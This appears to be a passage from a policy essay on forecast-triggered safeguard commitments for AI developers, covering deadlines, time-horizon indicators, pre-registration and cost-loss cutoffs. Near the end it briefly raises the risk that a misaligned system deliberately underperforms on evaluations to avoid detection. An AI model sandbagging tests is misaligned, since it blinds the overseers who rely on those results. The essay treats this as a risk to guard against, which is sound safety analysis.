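The deadline, date T in the rule, should depend on how long the safeguards take to build and how often the developer can reconsider. The hypothetical developer needs 90 days to build its safeguards and makes a new forecast after each evaluation, every 45 days. If the forecast on day 0 triggers the commitment, the safeguards will be ready on day 90. If it doesn't, the next forecast that could trigger it is on day 45, and the safeguards would then be ready on day 135.

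The forecast on day 0 is therefore the last one that can fully protect against a crossing between days 90 and 135. A later crossing can wait for the next forecast. This gives the formula:

*T = date of the forecast + lead time + evaluation interval*

For the first forecast, T is 0 + 90 + 45, or day 135. The evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks in METR's case. If the results from the day-45 checkpoint arrive on day 59, safeguards started then will be ready on day 149, so T should move to day 149.

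If T is too early, the forecast misses crossings it should cover. Suppose the developer forecasts only 90 days ahead and the model will cross on day 120. The first forecast doesn't cover that date. The second does, but even if it triggers the commitment on day 45, the safeguards will be 15 days late. If T is too late, false alarms become more common, because a crossing is more likely over a longer period. In the earlier example, the chance of a crossing was 10% by day 90 and 40% by day 180, so only the later date would exceed the 25% cutoff. Anyone who can choose T afterwards can therefore often determine whether the forecast exceeds the cutoff.

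A deadline can be fixed, such as "by the end of this run", or rolling, such as "within 90 days" of each forecast. A fixed deadline is easier to judge because there is one question with one answer, but each new forecast covers less time. If a model that has not yet crossed has a 0.3% chance of crossing each day, the chance of a crossing by day 180 is 42% on day 0, 24% on day 90 and 13% on day 135. Revised forecasts can therefore fall even when the pace of progress has not changed. A fixed deadline also leaves out what happens after the run. In a 180-day run, a forecast made on day 170 covers only the next 10 days, even if the developer needs 90 days to build its safeguards.

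The formula produces a rolling deadline, which always leaves enough time to build. In the same example, a forecast for the next 135 days stays at 33% until a crossing happens. But rolling forecasts overlap, so one surprise can look like several separate errors. A crossing on day 100, for example, falls within the periods covered by the forecasts from days 0, 45 and 90. The period also extends past the end of the run, so the definition must cover later versions of the model and perhaps its successor. A developer could use a rolling deadline for the commitment and a fixed one to score its forecasts.

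### Where the test falls short of the danger

A long time horizon is a measurable indicator of a capability that is hard to test directly, and isn't dangerous in itself. METR used it this way when it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes, was a low-risk improvement in terms of the risks from automated AI research and "rogue replication".

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clearer goals than most real work. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. At that ratio, a model with a 12-hour time horizon in software would have one of only 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. Because results can differ this much between areas, a biology threshold would need its own indicator.

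The probability of the indicator can differ from the probability of the dangerous capability. Suppose the indicator is a 12-hour score, and a model has a 40% chance of getting it. Suppose also that the model has a 50% chance of having the dangerous capability if it gets that score, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The chance that it has the capability is then 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 23%. The forecast for the indicator would exceed a 25% cutoff, but the forecast for the capability would not. Only the indicator forecast can be checked against a test result, so the commitment should use the indicator, and the developer should publish its reasons for linking the indicator to the danger.

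Karnofsky recommends practical tests that a model must be able to pass if it is to do well on the hardest relevant evaluation. If the indicator really is a prerequisite for the capability, a model can't become dangerous before it reaches the indicator. The chance of reaching the indicator is then at least as high as the chance of the capability, so defining the event by the indicator may cause false alarms but won't by itself cause misses. It is hard to show that an indicator is a prerequisite, since a model could be bad at long software tasks and still be an excellent weapons adviser.

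A threshold can also lie beyond what the test can measure. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The news site The Decoder reported that the model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. If the hypothetical developer had chosen a threshold of 40 hours, forecasters could still give a probability, but no test result could show whether they were right.

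The 12-hour threshold is within the range, though uncomfortably close to the top. A developer could commit to building longer tasks before it needs them to test its models, as METR (2026) says METR itself must do. But that takes time, and forecasters would have to predict scores on a test that doesn't exist yet. A better fallback is to declare that any score beyond the reliable range counts as a crossing. This follows Karnofsky's reasoning about limit evals, which is that a developer with no harder practical test should assume the danger may be real.

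### Outcomes that nobody observes

A forecast must assume something about what the developer will do, because the developer may act differently after seeing the forecast. The natural assumption, which Abaluck's design also uses, is that training continues as planned. The developer has to record the plan, including the amount of compute and the training schedule. Otherwise it can excuse any bad forecast by claiming that the plan changed.

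If triggering the commitment permanently stops the run, nobody finds out what would have happened. With a 25% cutoff, the developer would see outcomes only for forecasts of 25% or less. It could check whether crossings it considered 10% likely happened 10% of the time, but it could not check its 60% forecasts or count its false alarms.

Stopping the run can also distort the forecasts. Economists and computer scientists have studied this in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each possible action and the decision-maker then chooses an action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires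 B, and the expert earns nothing for correcting the forecast about A. If the expert instead claims B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert can expect a reward.

The same incentive could lead to forecasts that are too low. Suppose the current forecast of a crossing is 15%, the cutoff is 25%, and the developer pays forecasters for reducing the expected squared error. A forecaster who believes the true chance is 35% earns nothing if she reports 35%, because the run stops. If she reports 24%, training continues, and she expects to be paid for reducing the squared error by (0.35 − 0.15)² − (0.35 − 0.24)², or about 0.028.

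This problem is much smaller if triggering the commitment adds safeguards but lets training continue. Better security for the weights doesn't stop a model from reaching a 12-hour time horizon, so the developer observes the outcome either way. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) note in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that ordinary prediction markets work well when outcomes don't depend on the chosen action. But the safeguards must not affect the score, so if they include training the model to refuse requests, evaluators should test a version without that training. Forecasts of harm don't benefit in the same way, because safeguards are supposed to prevent harm. In Abaluck's example, adding them would make the forecast's condition false.

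A temporary pause is also manageable if the deadline depends on training progress. If the developer asks whether the model will cross the threshold before it has used a stated amount of computing, a 90-day pause only delays the answer. For the commitment itself, T must still be a calendar date, because building safeguards takes calendar time.

For runs that do stop, forecasters can build a record on intermediate questions, similar to the easier events on which Abaluck would test his AI forecasters. The hypothetical developer could save its day-45 checkpoint, collect forecasts of its score, and only then test it. It could do this even if it stopped training the same day. In Wang and Pfeiffer's formal version, the decision-maker pays experts for predicting an observable proxy related to the real outcome. The payment no longer depends on the decision, so experts have no reason to manipulate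 the decision. In simulations with two possible actions, this method performed about as well as a statistical model that had all the experts' information. However, someone who predicts a checkpoint's score well may not be able to predict a sudden jump four months later.

Decision-market theory has a more exact solution, which requires choosing the action partly at random. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove that a market can reliably reward honesty about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides the score by the chosen action's probability. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

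For an AI developer that has committed to stop training when a forecast exceeds a cutoff, this would mean sometimes continuing the run anyway. With a 5% chance of continuing, the developer would multiply the score by 20 when it did. Lowering that chance would reduce the danger but increase the possible payments without limit. Chen and colleagues concede that even their manager's promise to risk hiring the slower programmer is "simply not credible behavior". A promise to risk training a dangerous model would be harder to defend, and it would produce little evidence. If the forecast exceeded the cutoff once a year, the developer would wait an average of 20 years to observe its first outcome.

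## Fixing the forecasting procedure in advance

Even with a precisely defined event, a developer can calculate very different probabilities from the same data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of leading models doubles every 196.5 days if the trend line starts with models from 2019, every 130.8 days if it starts in 2023, and every 88.6 days if it starts in 2024.

Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to know whether its next model will get from 4 hours to 12 by day 180, the end of the training run. It can turn a doubling time into a probability in four steps:

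1. Express the gap in doublings. Going from 4 hours to 12 takes log₂(12/4), or 1.585 doublings.
2. Divide 180 days by the doubling time to get the expected growth. At 88.6 days per doubling, this is 2.03 doublings.
3. Choose an error size. Here, actual growth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the expected growth, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings.
4. Find the share of that distribution above 1.585 doublings.

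The probability is Φ((180/*d* − 1.585)/*s*), where *d* is the doubling time, *s* is the error size, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Expected doublings in 180 days | P(crossing by day 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.03 | 81% |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.38 | 34% |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 0.92 | 9% |

With a 25% cutoff, the developer would have to build the safeguards if it started the trend line in 2023 or 2024, but not if it started in 2019. With the earlier deadline of day 135 and the same error, the probabilities fall to 45%, 13% and 4%, so only the 2024 line triggers the commitment. The calculation assumes the developer's next model will follow the trend for leading models from all companies.

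The error size is also an assumption, and it matters almost as much as the starting year:

| Trend line starts in | Error of 0.25 doublings | Error of 0.5 | Error of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| 2023 | 20% | 34% | 42% |
| 2019 | 0.4% | 9% | 25.2% |

At a 25% cutoff, one of the three lines triggers the commitment if we assume the smallest error, two do if we assume the middle one, and all three do if we assume the largest.

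METR's intervals give some idea of a realistic error. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 0.54 doublings, not counting uncertainty about growth. Some of this error cancels out when the developer uses the same tasks at the start and the end, because an unusually easy set of tasks inflates both scores. The growth rate is also uncertain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and the probability is 58% at 107 days and 18% at 161 days.

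### Which window to use

The best argument for using a recent window of data is that developers have changed how they train models. According to *AI in 2025*, a review published by the research organization FAR.AI, extensive training for step-by-step reasoning began only with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. A trend line fitted to data starting in 2019 mostly describes models trained in older ways.

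The argument against a short window is that it contains few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. Its author expects the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If so, a developer that chose the 2024 window would get false alarms.

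Recent results can support any of the three windows, depending on how METR analyzes them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, a gap of about the length of the hypothetical run. METR's January figure for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is 1.75 doublings more and lies between the predictions of the 2023 and 2024 lines. Between the two estimates, METR made a correction in March that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the growth could be as high as 2.1 doublings on a consistent basis. But METR's figure for Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks is 7 hours 11 minutes, which means growth of only about 1.0 doublings, close to the prediction of the 2019 line.

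### What the developer has to declare

The window is one of nine choices that the developer should fix. The entries below are invented.

| Choice | Example declaration |
|---|---|
| Data and exclusions | METR's published results as archived on the registration date, with cheating counted as failure |
| Window | Models released since January 1, 2023 |
| Functional form | A constant doubling time |
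| Error model | Normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings over 180 days |
| Better elicitation | Add 0.3 doublings for improvements in prompts and tools during the run |
| Combination | One forecast counts, and the developer labels all others exploratory |
| Run dates | Days 0, 45, 90 and 135, using data available the day before |
| Missing data | Use the latest earlier result; if there is no forecast by the end of the day, the commitment triggers |
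| Code | Archived scripts, software versions and random seeds |

The data entry needs to specify the dataset version because revisions can reverse the decision. The doubling time since 2023 was 165.3 days on METR's older set of tasks and 130.8 days on the new set. This change raises the hypothetical developer's probability from 16% to 34%. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR calls the changed trend a natural consequence of updating its tasks without rigid selection criteria.

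A developer can't solve this by adding a constant to the old scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had tested on both sets. One doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a one-to-one relationship would take about 31 models tested on both sets. If the hypothetical developer expects to change tests during a run, it should plan to test far more than seven models on both versions.

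A model's estimated time horizon depends on the functional form of the curve used to convert task results into that estimate. When METR tried a range of reasonable curves on Opus 4.6, the highest time horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, a difference of 0.58 doublings. A simple curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

The other is the growth curve, which matters little over six months. The title of the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* names a real difficulty for long forecasts. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 130.8 days. The tenth doubling would come after 852 days, compared with 1,308 at a constant pace. But after 180 days, both curves have reached about 1.4 doublings, and the accelerating curve raises the probability of a crossing only from 34% to 36%.

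Better elicitation can raise scores suddenly. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new set of tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. The allowance in the table assumes that better methods will lengthen the time horizon by about 23%. Even this modest gain raises the 2023 line's forecast from 34% to 57%. If the historical trend already includes such gains, adding the allowance counts them twice, so the developer should explain why the trend doesn't include them.

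A developer has just as much choice in how to combine forecasts. For the three windows, the lowest forecast is 9%, the median 34%, the average 41% and the highest 81%. A developer that says "We will consider several methods" therefore commits to almost nothing unless it also says how it will combine their forecasts.

Rules for dates and missing data prevent choices that are harder to notice. METR says it may take time to measure a new model, or may skip a release. A developer that can pick its forecasting day could wait for a month when progress looks slow, or run the forecast just before METR adds a strong model. The rule that a missing forecast triggers the commitment removes the incentive to avoid making one.

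### Forecasting from training compute

Extrapolation over time depends on the future resembling the past and does not account for why models improved. A scaling law instead relates performance to training compute, which a developer knows for its existing models and plans in advance for the next one.

For a test scored from 0 to 100%, a common formula is *score* = σ(*a* + *b* log *C*), where *C* is training compute and σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses. The developer estimates *a* and *b* from earlier models, enters the compute it will have used by date T, and adds an error term.

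Suppose a developer's earlier models scored 30% after 10²⁵ training operations and 50% after 10²⁶. On the log-odds scale, ln(*score*/(1 − *score*)), these scores are −0.85 and 0, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.85. A model trained with 10²⁷ operations should therefore reach 0.85, or 70%. If the capability threshold is a score of 75%, which is 1.10 on this scale, and the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model has a 31% chance of crossing the threshold.

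METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers behind the leading companies, includes forecasts of this kind. A developer that adopts it fits scaling laws to estimate how much compute would take its models past the thresholds. Once its models are no longer safely behind the frontier, each scale-up also requires a written case, approved by a third party, that the next round won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. This reverses the burden of proof in a forecast trigger, because the developer must show before training that an unprotected crossing won't happen, rather than act only if one looks likely. The template doesn't set a probability cutoff or specify the form of the scaling law.

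Compute alone predicts some skills better than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the scores a given amount of compute can achieve with good further training. They set a limit that 98% of models with that much compute should not exceed, then checked it against models released in the next period, usually about three months long. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the limit was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, new models kept exceeding the limit because the scores achievable with the same compute were rising.

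This approach suits safety forecasts because it estimates what the best versions of a model can do, not the average. But Zhang and colleagues tested their lines only within the range of compute that earlier models covered. A developer that trains its largest model yet has to extend the line beyond that range, where these tests provide no evidence.

Outsiders would struggle to use training compute to forecast time horizons. Costa collected records for 62 selected models and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Most of the closed models had no compute estimate, and none of the open-weight models had a time horizon. Developers can fill in the missing figures for their own models, but each has only a few large models to learn from.

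### Two-stage methods

Two-stage methods first predict a model's general ability, then use that to predict its score on a particular task. The usual reason is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 models from 21 families and found that a single weighted average of their benchmark scores explained nearly 80% of the variation in those scores, and three together explained about 97%.

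In their method, families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but the relationship between ability and task score is the same for all of them. A forecaster can therefore combine data from models whose raw compute figures are not comparable. The hypothetical developer could test a checkpoint on cheap benchmarks, estimate its general ability, project that ability to day 180, and use the result to predict the score on the expensive test.

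Ruan and colleagues also pre-registered their forecasts, publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and testing them on 20 models that came out by September 1. They report that the formulas remained accurate on tasks where earlier researchers had seen abrupt jumps in ability, even for the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. This is good evidence that a jump in scores can be predicted from weaker models. However, the tests covered skills such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. The method also used the new models' actual scores on other benchmarks, so it didn't have to predict how capable the next generation would be.

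*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) takes that step by combining many benchmarks into one capability score. The score for leading models has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The upper end is about 1.5 times the lower end, as in METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023. Pooling many benchmarks has therefore not made the growth rate noticeably more certain.

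A single measure of ability may not be enough. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that several factors predicted economic benchmarks better than one general index in linear models, but the general index did better in models based on decision trees. A developer that declares "a two-stage method" without naming the second-stage model therefore leaves an important choice open.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

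In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods in a backtest, in which a forecaster uses only older data to predict results that are already known. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each later group by fitting each method to all the groups before it. The methods started from either compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a weighted average of other benchmarks or an Elo rating, which is based on which of two models' answers users prefer.

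The table gives each method's root-mean-square error for leading models, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through an average of benchmarks | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-stage methods, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training techniques. Predicting from compute through Elo was much worse than predicting directly, so an extra stage doesn't always help. There were few leading models to test, and some test periods were only two months long, so Pimpale and colleagues caution that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

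They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast what AI agents would score in January 2026. They made a low forecast from their own simple setup and a high one that included the best public results. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much scores depend on elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with their setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

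By the end of 2025, leading models had fallen short of the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified and beaten the one for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports a leading score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviewed a public forecasting survey, gives a final 2025 figure of 82% for Cybench. The survey's forecast for SWE-bench comes from AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

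| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low and high forecasts | Survey forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% and 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% and 66% | 62% | 82% |

The high forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench and 16 points too low on Cybench. The SWE-bench error would more than double if measured against the 74% that *AI in 2025* gives for the same Claude model. The survey relied on human judgment, but its errors were nearly the same size and in the same directions, so averaging the two forecasts would have barely improved accuracy.

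Errors of this size could easily produce a wrong decision. Suppose a developer had used the high forecasts with a 25% cutoff and assumed normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the figure from the backtest. For a capability threshold of 80% on Cybench, the forecast probability of a crossing would have been 7%, below the cutoff, even though the threshold was crossed. Doubling the standard deviation raises the probability only to 23%. For a threshold of 85% on SWE-bench, the probability would have been 58%, causing a false alarm. These thresholds were chosen in hindsight to show the problem, but neither forecast was unusually bad.

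Pimpale and colleagues' third forecast was for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which a score of 1 matches human experts. They predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026. Epoch AI judged the survey's median forecast for this benchmark "basically right", so the RE-Bench results surprised human forecasters less than the Cybench results did. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but it gives a developer little help in deciding when to start a 90-day project.

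### Human and AI forecasters

People can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a new training method the developer has just tried, but they can also bring their general expectations to every question. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organization's staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st among the 413 participants in the 2025 survey. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected. But one did worst on SWE-bench and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they predicted too much progress. Someone who generally expects rapid progress will look perceptive whenever progress is rapid, so a developer should judge its forecasters on many questions.

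A developer can fix in advance who is on a human panel, what information they get, when they must answer and how it will combine their answers, though it can't fix how they reason. With an AI forecaster, it can also archive the model version and prompts and fix the number of runs.

Abaluck's ForecastBench comparison showed that AI forecasters still trail the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, reports that professionals also still led individual AI systems on the FutureEval leaderboard. It cautions against claims of parity that rely on backtests, because information about the answers can leak to the AI.

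The best model in each of Abaluck's rounds looks better than it is, because it was partly lucky. He therefore also reports the accuracy of the model he would have chosen based on earlier rounds. Before seeing the forecasts, a developer should likewise name its AI forecaster or declare a rule for choosing one based on the models' past records.

### What pre-registration fixes

Pre-registration prevents the developer from choosing among the 81%, 34% and 9% forecasts. If it registered the 2023 window, then under a 25% cutoff it must build the safeguards, provided that others can verify that the plan came before the forecast.

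Fixing the procedure in advance doesn't stop the developer from registering a bad window. METR's results are already public, so the developer can calculate all three forecasts, register the 2019 window, and then announce that its declared procedure gives 9%, all while complying with the plan. An honest developer could choose the same window because it prefers a longer record, and its forecast would be just as wrong if progress has sped up.

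The developer could make this harder by registering the procedure several runs ahead, before it knows how capable its next starting model will be. It could also declare a rule for choosing the window, such as using the one with the smallest error in a backtest of 180-day forecasts, and let an outside party run the test. It would then have to defend a rule that applies to every run instead of a choice that happens to suit one. However, there are so few leading models that chance might largely determine which window has the smallest error.

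Registration also helps only if people follow the plan. Ruan and colleagues promised to report on their forecasts after four months, and did. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their cutoffs for success before the analysis, identified the exact dataset with a hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does), and reported every departure from the plan. These are good models, but two papers can't show how often researchers depart from registered plans. Also, neither team faced a burdensome obligation if its results were unfavorable.

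A developer should expect some departures from the procedure for ordinary reasons, such as a test that breaks or a supplier that withdraws an AI model. When METR re-estimated its time horizons, it covered only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies no longer offered some of the others. The safest rule is to report each departure with its reason and, where still possible, to run the original procedure as well. If the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, the higher one should count, so that a developer can't use a minor technical problem to escape a large obligation.

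### When there may be no warning

Every method so far assumes that some measurable sign comes before the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't justify this assumption. A precursor might exist but give less warning than expected, so the capability arrives before the next evaluation. Or it might appear at the same time as the capability because the same improvement caused both. They add that a breakthrough in training or elicitation could produce a jump that no evaluation of current models would predict.

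In the hypothetical run, a new training technique might lift the model from 5 hours to 15 hours on day 60. None of the three trend lines accounts for that technique, so following the declared procedure perfectly would not help predict the jump. Ruan and colleagues did predict some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly, which partly answers this objection, but weaker models' results on other tests already showed signs of those jumps.

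A developer can allow for surprises in its error model by adding a separate chance of a jump. This is better than simply widening a normal distribution, which raises forecasts below 50% but lowers those above it, as when the 2024 line falls from 81% to 67%. If there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that guarantees a crossing, the 2019 line's forecast rises from 9% to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.09, or about 18%, and the 2023 line's rises from 34% to about 40%. Nobody knows the right figure for this chance, so the developer would have to choose it by judgment and declare it with the rest of the procedure.

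A developer can also declare several methods that rely on different information, such as a trend line, a scaling law from its own checkpoints and a panel of people who know about its unpublished research. Three trend lines fitted to METR's data would not be enough, because they would all rely on the same source. In Costa's records, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's program, and he warns that repeated measurements from one source are not independent. A rule that lets any one method trigger the commitment would detect more threshold crossings but also raise more false alarms.

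The most useful protection is a parallel trigger based on observed results. If any evaluation puts the model at 12 hours, the developer must start building the safeguards, whatever the forecast. Adding a forecast trigger to an ordinary if-then commitment can then make the duty begin earlier but never later. If the forecast misses a jump, the hypothetical developer would still be without the safeguards for up to 135 days, the same as with no forecast.

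This works only for capabilities that the evaluations can detect. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might deliberately do badly on tests, and it could be dangerous to train or use internally before its evaluation is finished. An observed trigger could come too late, and a forecast based on the same tests would be misleading. For those risks, developers would do better to require the safeguards before every large training run, as OpenAI did in cybersecurity when it planned for each new model as though it could reach High.

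## Choosing the probability cutoff

A registered procedure produces a probability, but the developer still has to decide how high that probability must be before acting. The 25% cutoff in the hypothetical developer's examples was arbitrary. A reasoned cutoff depends on how burdensome early safeguards are and how much harm they would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of building the safeguards early, L the expected loss from a crossing without them, and e the share of that loss that they prevent. If the forecast probability of a crossing is p, the developer has two options:

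- Building early costs C for certain, plus an expected p(1 − e)L for the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent.
- Not building early has an expected cost of pL.

Building early is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to C < peL. The developer should therefore act when

*p > C/(eL)*

Suppose the safeguards cost $40 million, an unprotected crossing has an expected loss of $1 billion, and the safeguards prevent 80% of that loss. The cutoff is 40/(0.8 × 1,000), or 5%.

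| | Crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Build early | $240 million | $40 million |
| Don't build early | $1,000 million | $0 |

At a probability of 5%, building early and not building both have an expected cost of $50 million. At 2%, building early has an expected cost of $44 million, compared with $20 million for not building, so the developer should accept the risk.

The rule comes from weather forecasting, and Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to Ångström in 1922. A 5% cutoff is ordinary in that field. Richardson lists cost-to-loss ratios of 2% to 5% for orchard owners, 3% for raisin drying and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, focuses on ratios of about 1% to 20% for severe weather. Waiting to take a precaution until the danger is more likely than not is right only if the precaution costs half as much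 as the harm it would prevent.

C and L need careful definitions. If the developer also has an observed trigger, it will build the safeguards after a crossing anyway, so L covers only the harm expected during the gap of up to 135 days. Because the developer would then pay the $40 million after a crossing whatever it decided earlier, the formula becomes C/(C + eL) and the cutoff becomes 4.8%, which is a small change. Reusing the safeguards can lower the cutoff much more. If the developer expects to need them for its next model a year later, C is only the cost of having them a year early. If that cost is $4 million, the cutoff falls to 0.5%.

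### How uncertain losses move the cutoff

The expected loss is the chance that an unprotected crossing leads to harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage gives the $1 billion in the example. Both figures are hard to estimate, and either could easily be off by a factor of ten. The table shows the cutoff for each combination of the two, with C and e unchanged.

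| Chance of harm after an unprotected crossing | $10 billion in harm | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never act | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

"Never act" means that the safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevent, even if a crossing were certain. A tenfold change in the estimate of either the cost or the harm moves the cutoff tenfold, so two reasonable people could choose cutoffs of 0.5% and 50% for the same model.

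A developer who is unsure how likely harm is should base the cutoff on the average probability rather than the middle of the table. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% chances of harm seem equally plausible, the average is 3.7%. With $100 billion in harm, the expected loss is $3.7 billion and the cutoff is 1.4%. The 10% possibility contributes most of the expected loss, so this kind of uncertainty is a reason for a lower cutoff.

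Setting the cutoff too low also does less damage than setting it too high. An unnecessary early start wastes at most $40 million. If the expected loss is really $1 billion, a developer that ignores a 49% forecast because its cutoff is 50% accepts an expected cost of $490 million instead of $138 million.

The share e is uncertain too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If the safeguards prevent 40% of the loss, the cutoff is 10%, and if they prevent 8%, it is 50%. Applied mechanically, the rule therefore lets a developer with poor safeguards wait longer before acting. Such a developer should look for a better response rather than treat its higher cutoff as reassurance.

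Finally, the cost-loss rule treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Some regulators are more cautious about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit that lowers the acceptable probability 100-fold for each tenfold increase in deaths, whereas the cost-loss rule would lower the cutoff only tenfold. A developer that wants to be similarly cautious can give extra weight to the largest losses when it calculates L.

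### What cutoffs of 5% and 50% would do

The three trend lines for the hypothetical run gave 81%, 34% and 9% chances of a crossing by day 180. The table applies both cutoffs to these probabilities and gives the expected costs if L is $1 billion.

| Forecast | 5% cutoff | 50% cutoff | Expected cost of building early | Expected cost of not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | Build | Build | $202 million | $810 million |
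| 34% | Build | Don't build | $108 million | $340 million |
| 9% | Build | Don't build | $58 million | $90 million |

If L is only $100 million, the 50% cutoff is correct. Building early in response to the 34% forecast would then cost $47 million, compared with $34 million for not building.

With a 5% cutoff, the developer has to build regardless of which window it registered. If the error is 0.5 doublings, the commitment is triggered for any doubling time shorter than about 236 days, and the slowest of the three lines has a doubling time of 196.5 days. A low cutoff therefore leaves the developer much less to gain from choosing a convenient window, but it makes the assumed error size more important. If the developer assumes an error of 0.25 doublings, the slowest line gives a probability of 0.4%, and the commitment isn't triggered.

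If the errors are symmetric, their size doesn't affect whether the probability exceeds a 50% cutoff. It does so exactly when the expected growth is enough to reach the threshold, which here requires a doubling time below about 114 days. A developer with this cutoff is acting on its best guess, however uncertain that guess is, and doesn't need to calculate a probability.

With a low cutoff, most alarms will be false even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Of 20 alarms triggered by forecasts just above 5%, about 19 will not be followed by a crossing. The safeguards for all 20 will cost $800 million and prevent an expected $800 million of harm, so the developer breaks even. But after 19 sets of unneeded safeguards, managers may take the next alarm less seriously, so the developer should tell them in advance how many false alarms to expect.

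### Who pays and who is harmed

The developer pays for the safeguards, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose the developer would bear a tenth of the $1 billion loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its business. If it counts only its own losses, L is $100 million and its cutoff is 50%, even though society's is 5%.

Competition can widen the difference. If building early would delay a release and the developer would lose $100 million in business to rivals, C rises to $140 million and the private cutoff rises to 175%, so no forecast could make building early worthwhile for the developer. Society doesn't lose that $100 million, because the rivals gain it. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, rivals wouldn't gain that business, and the private cutoff would return to 50%.

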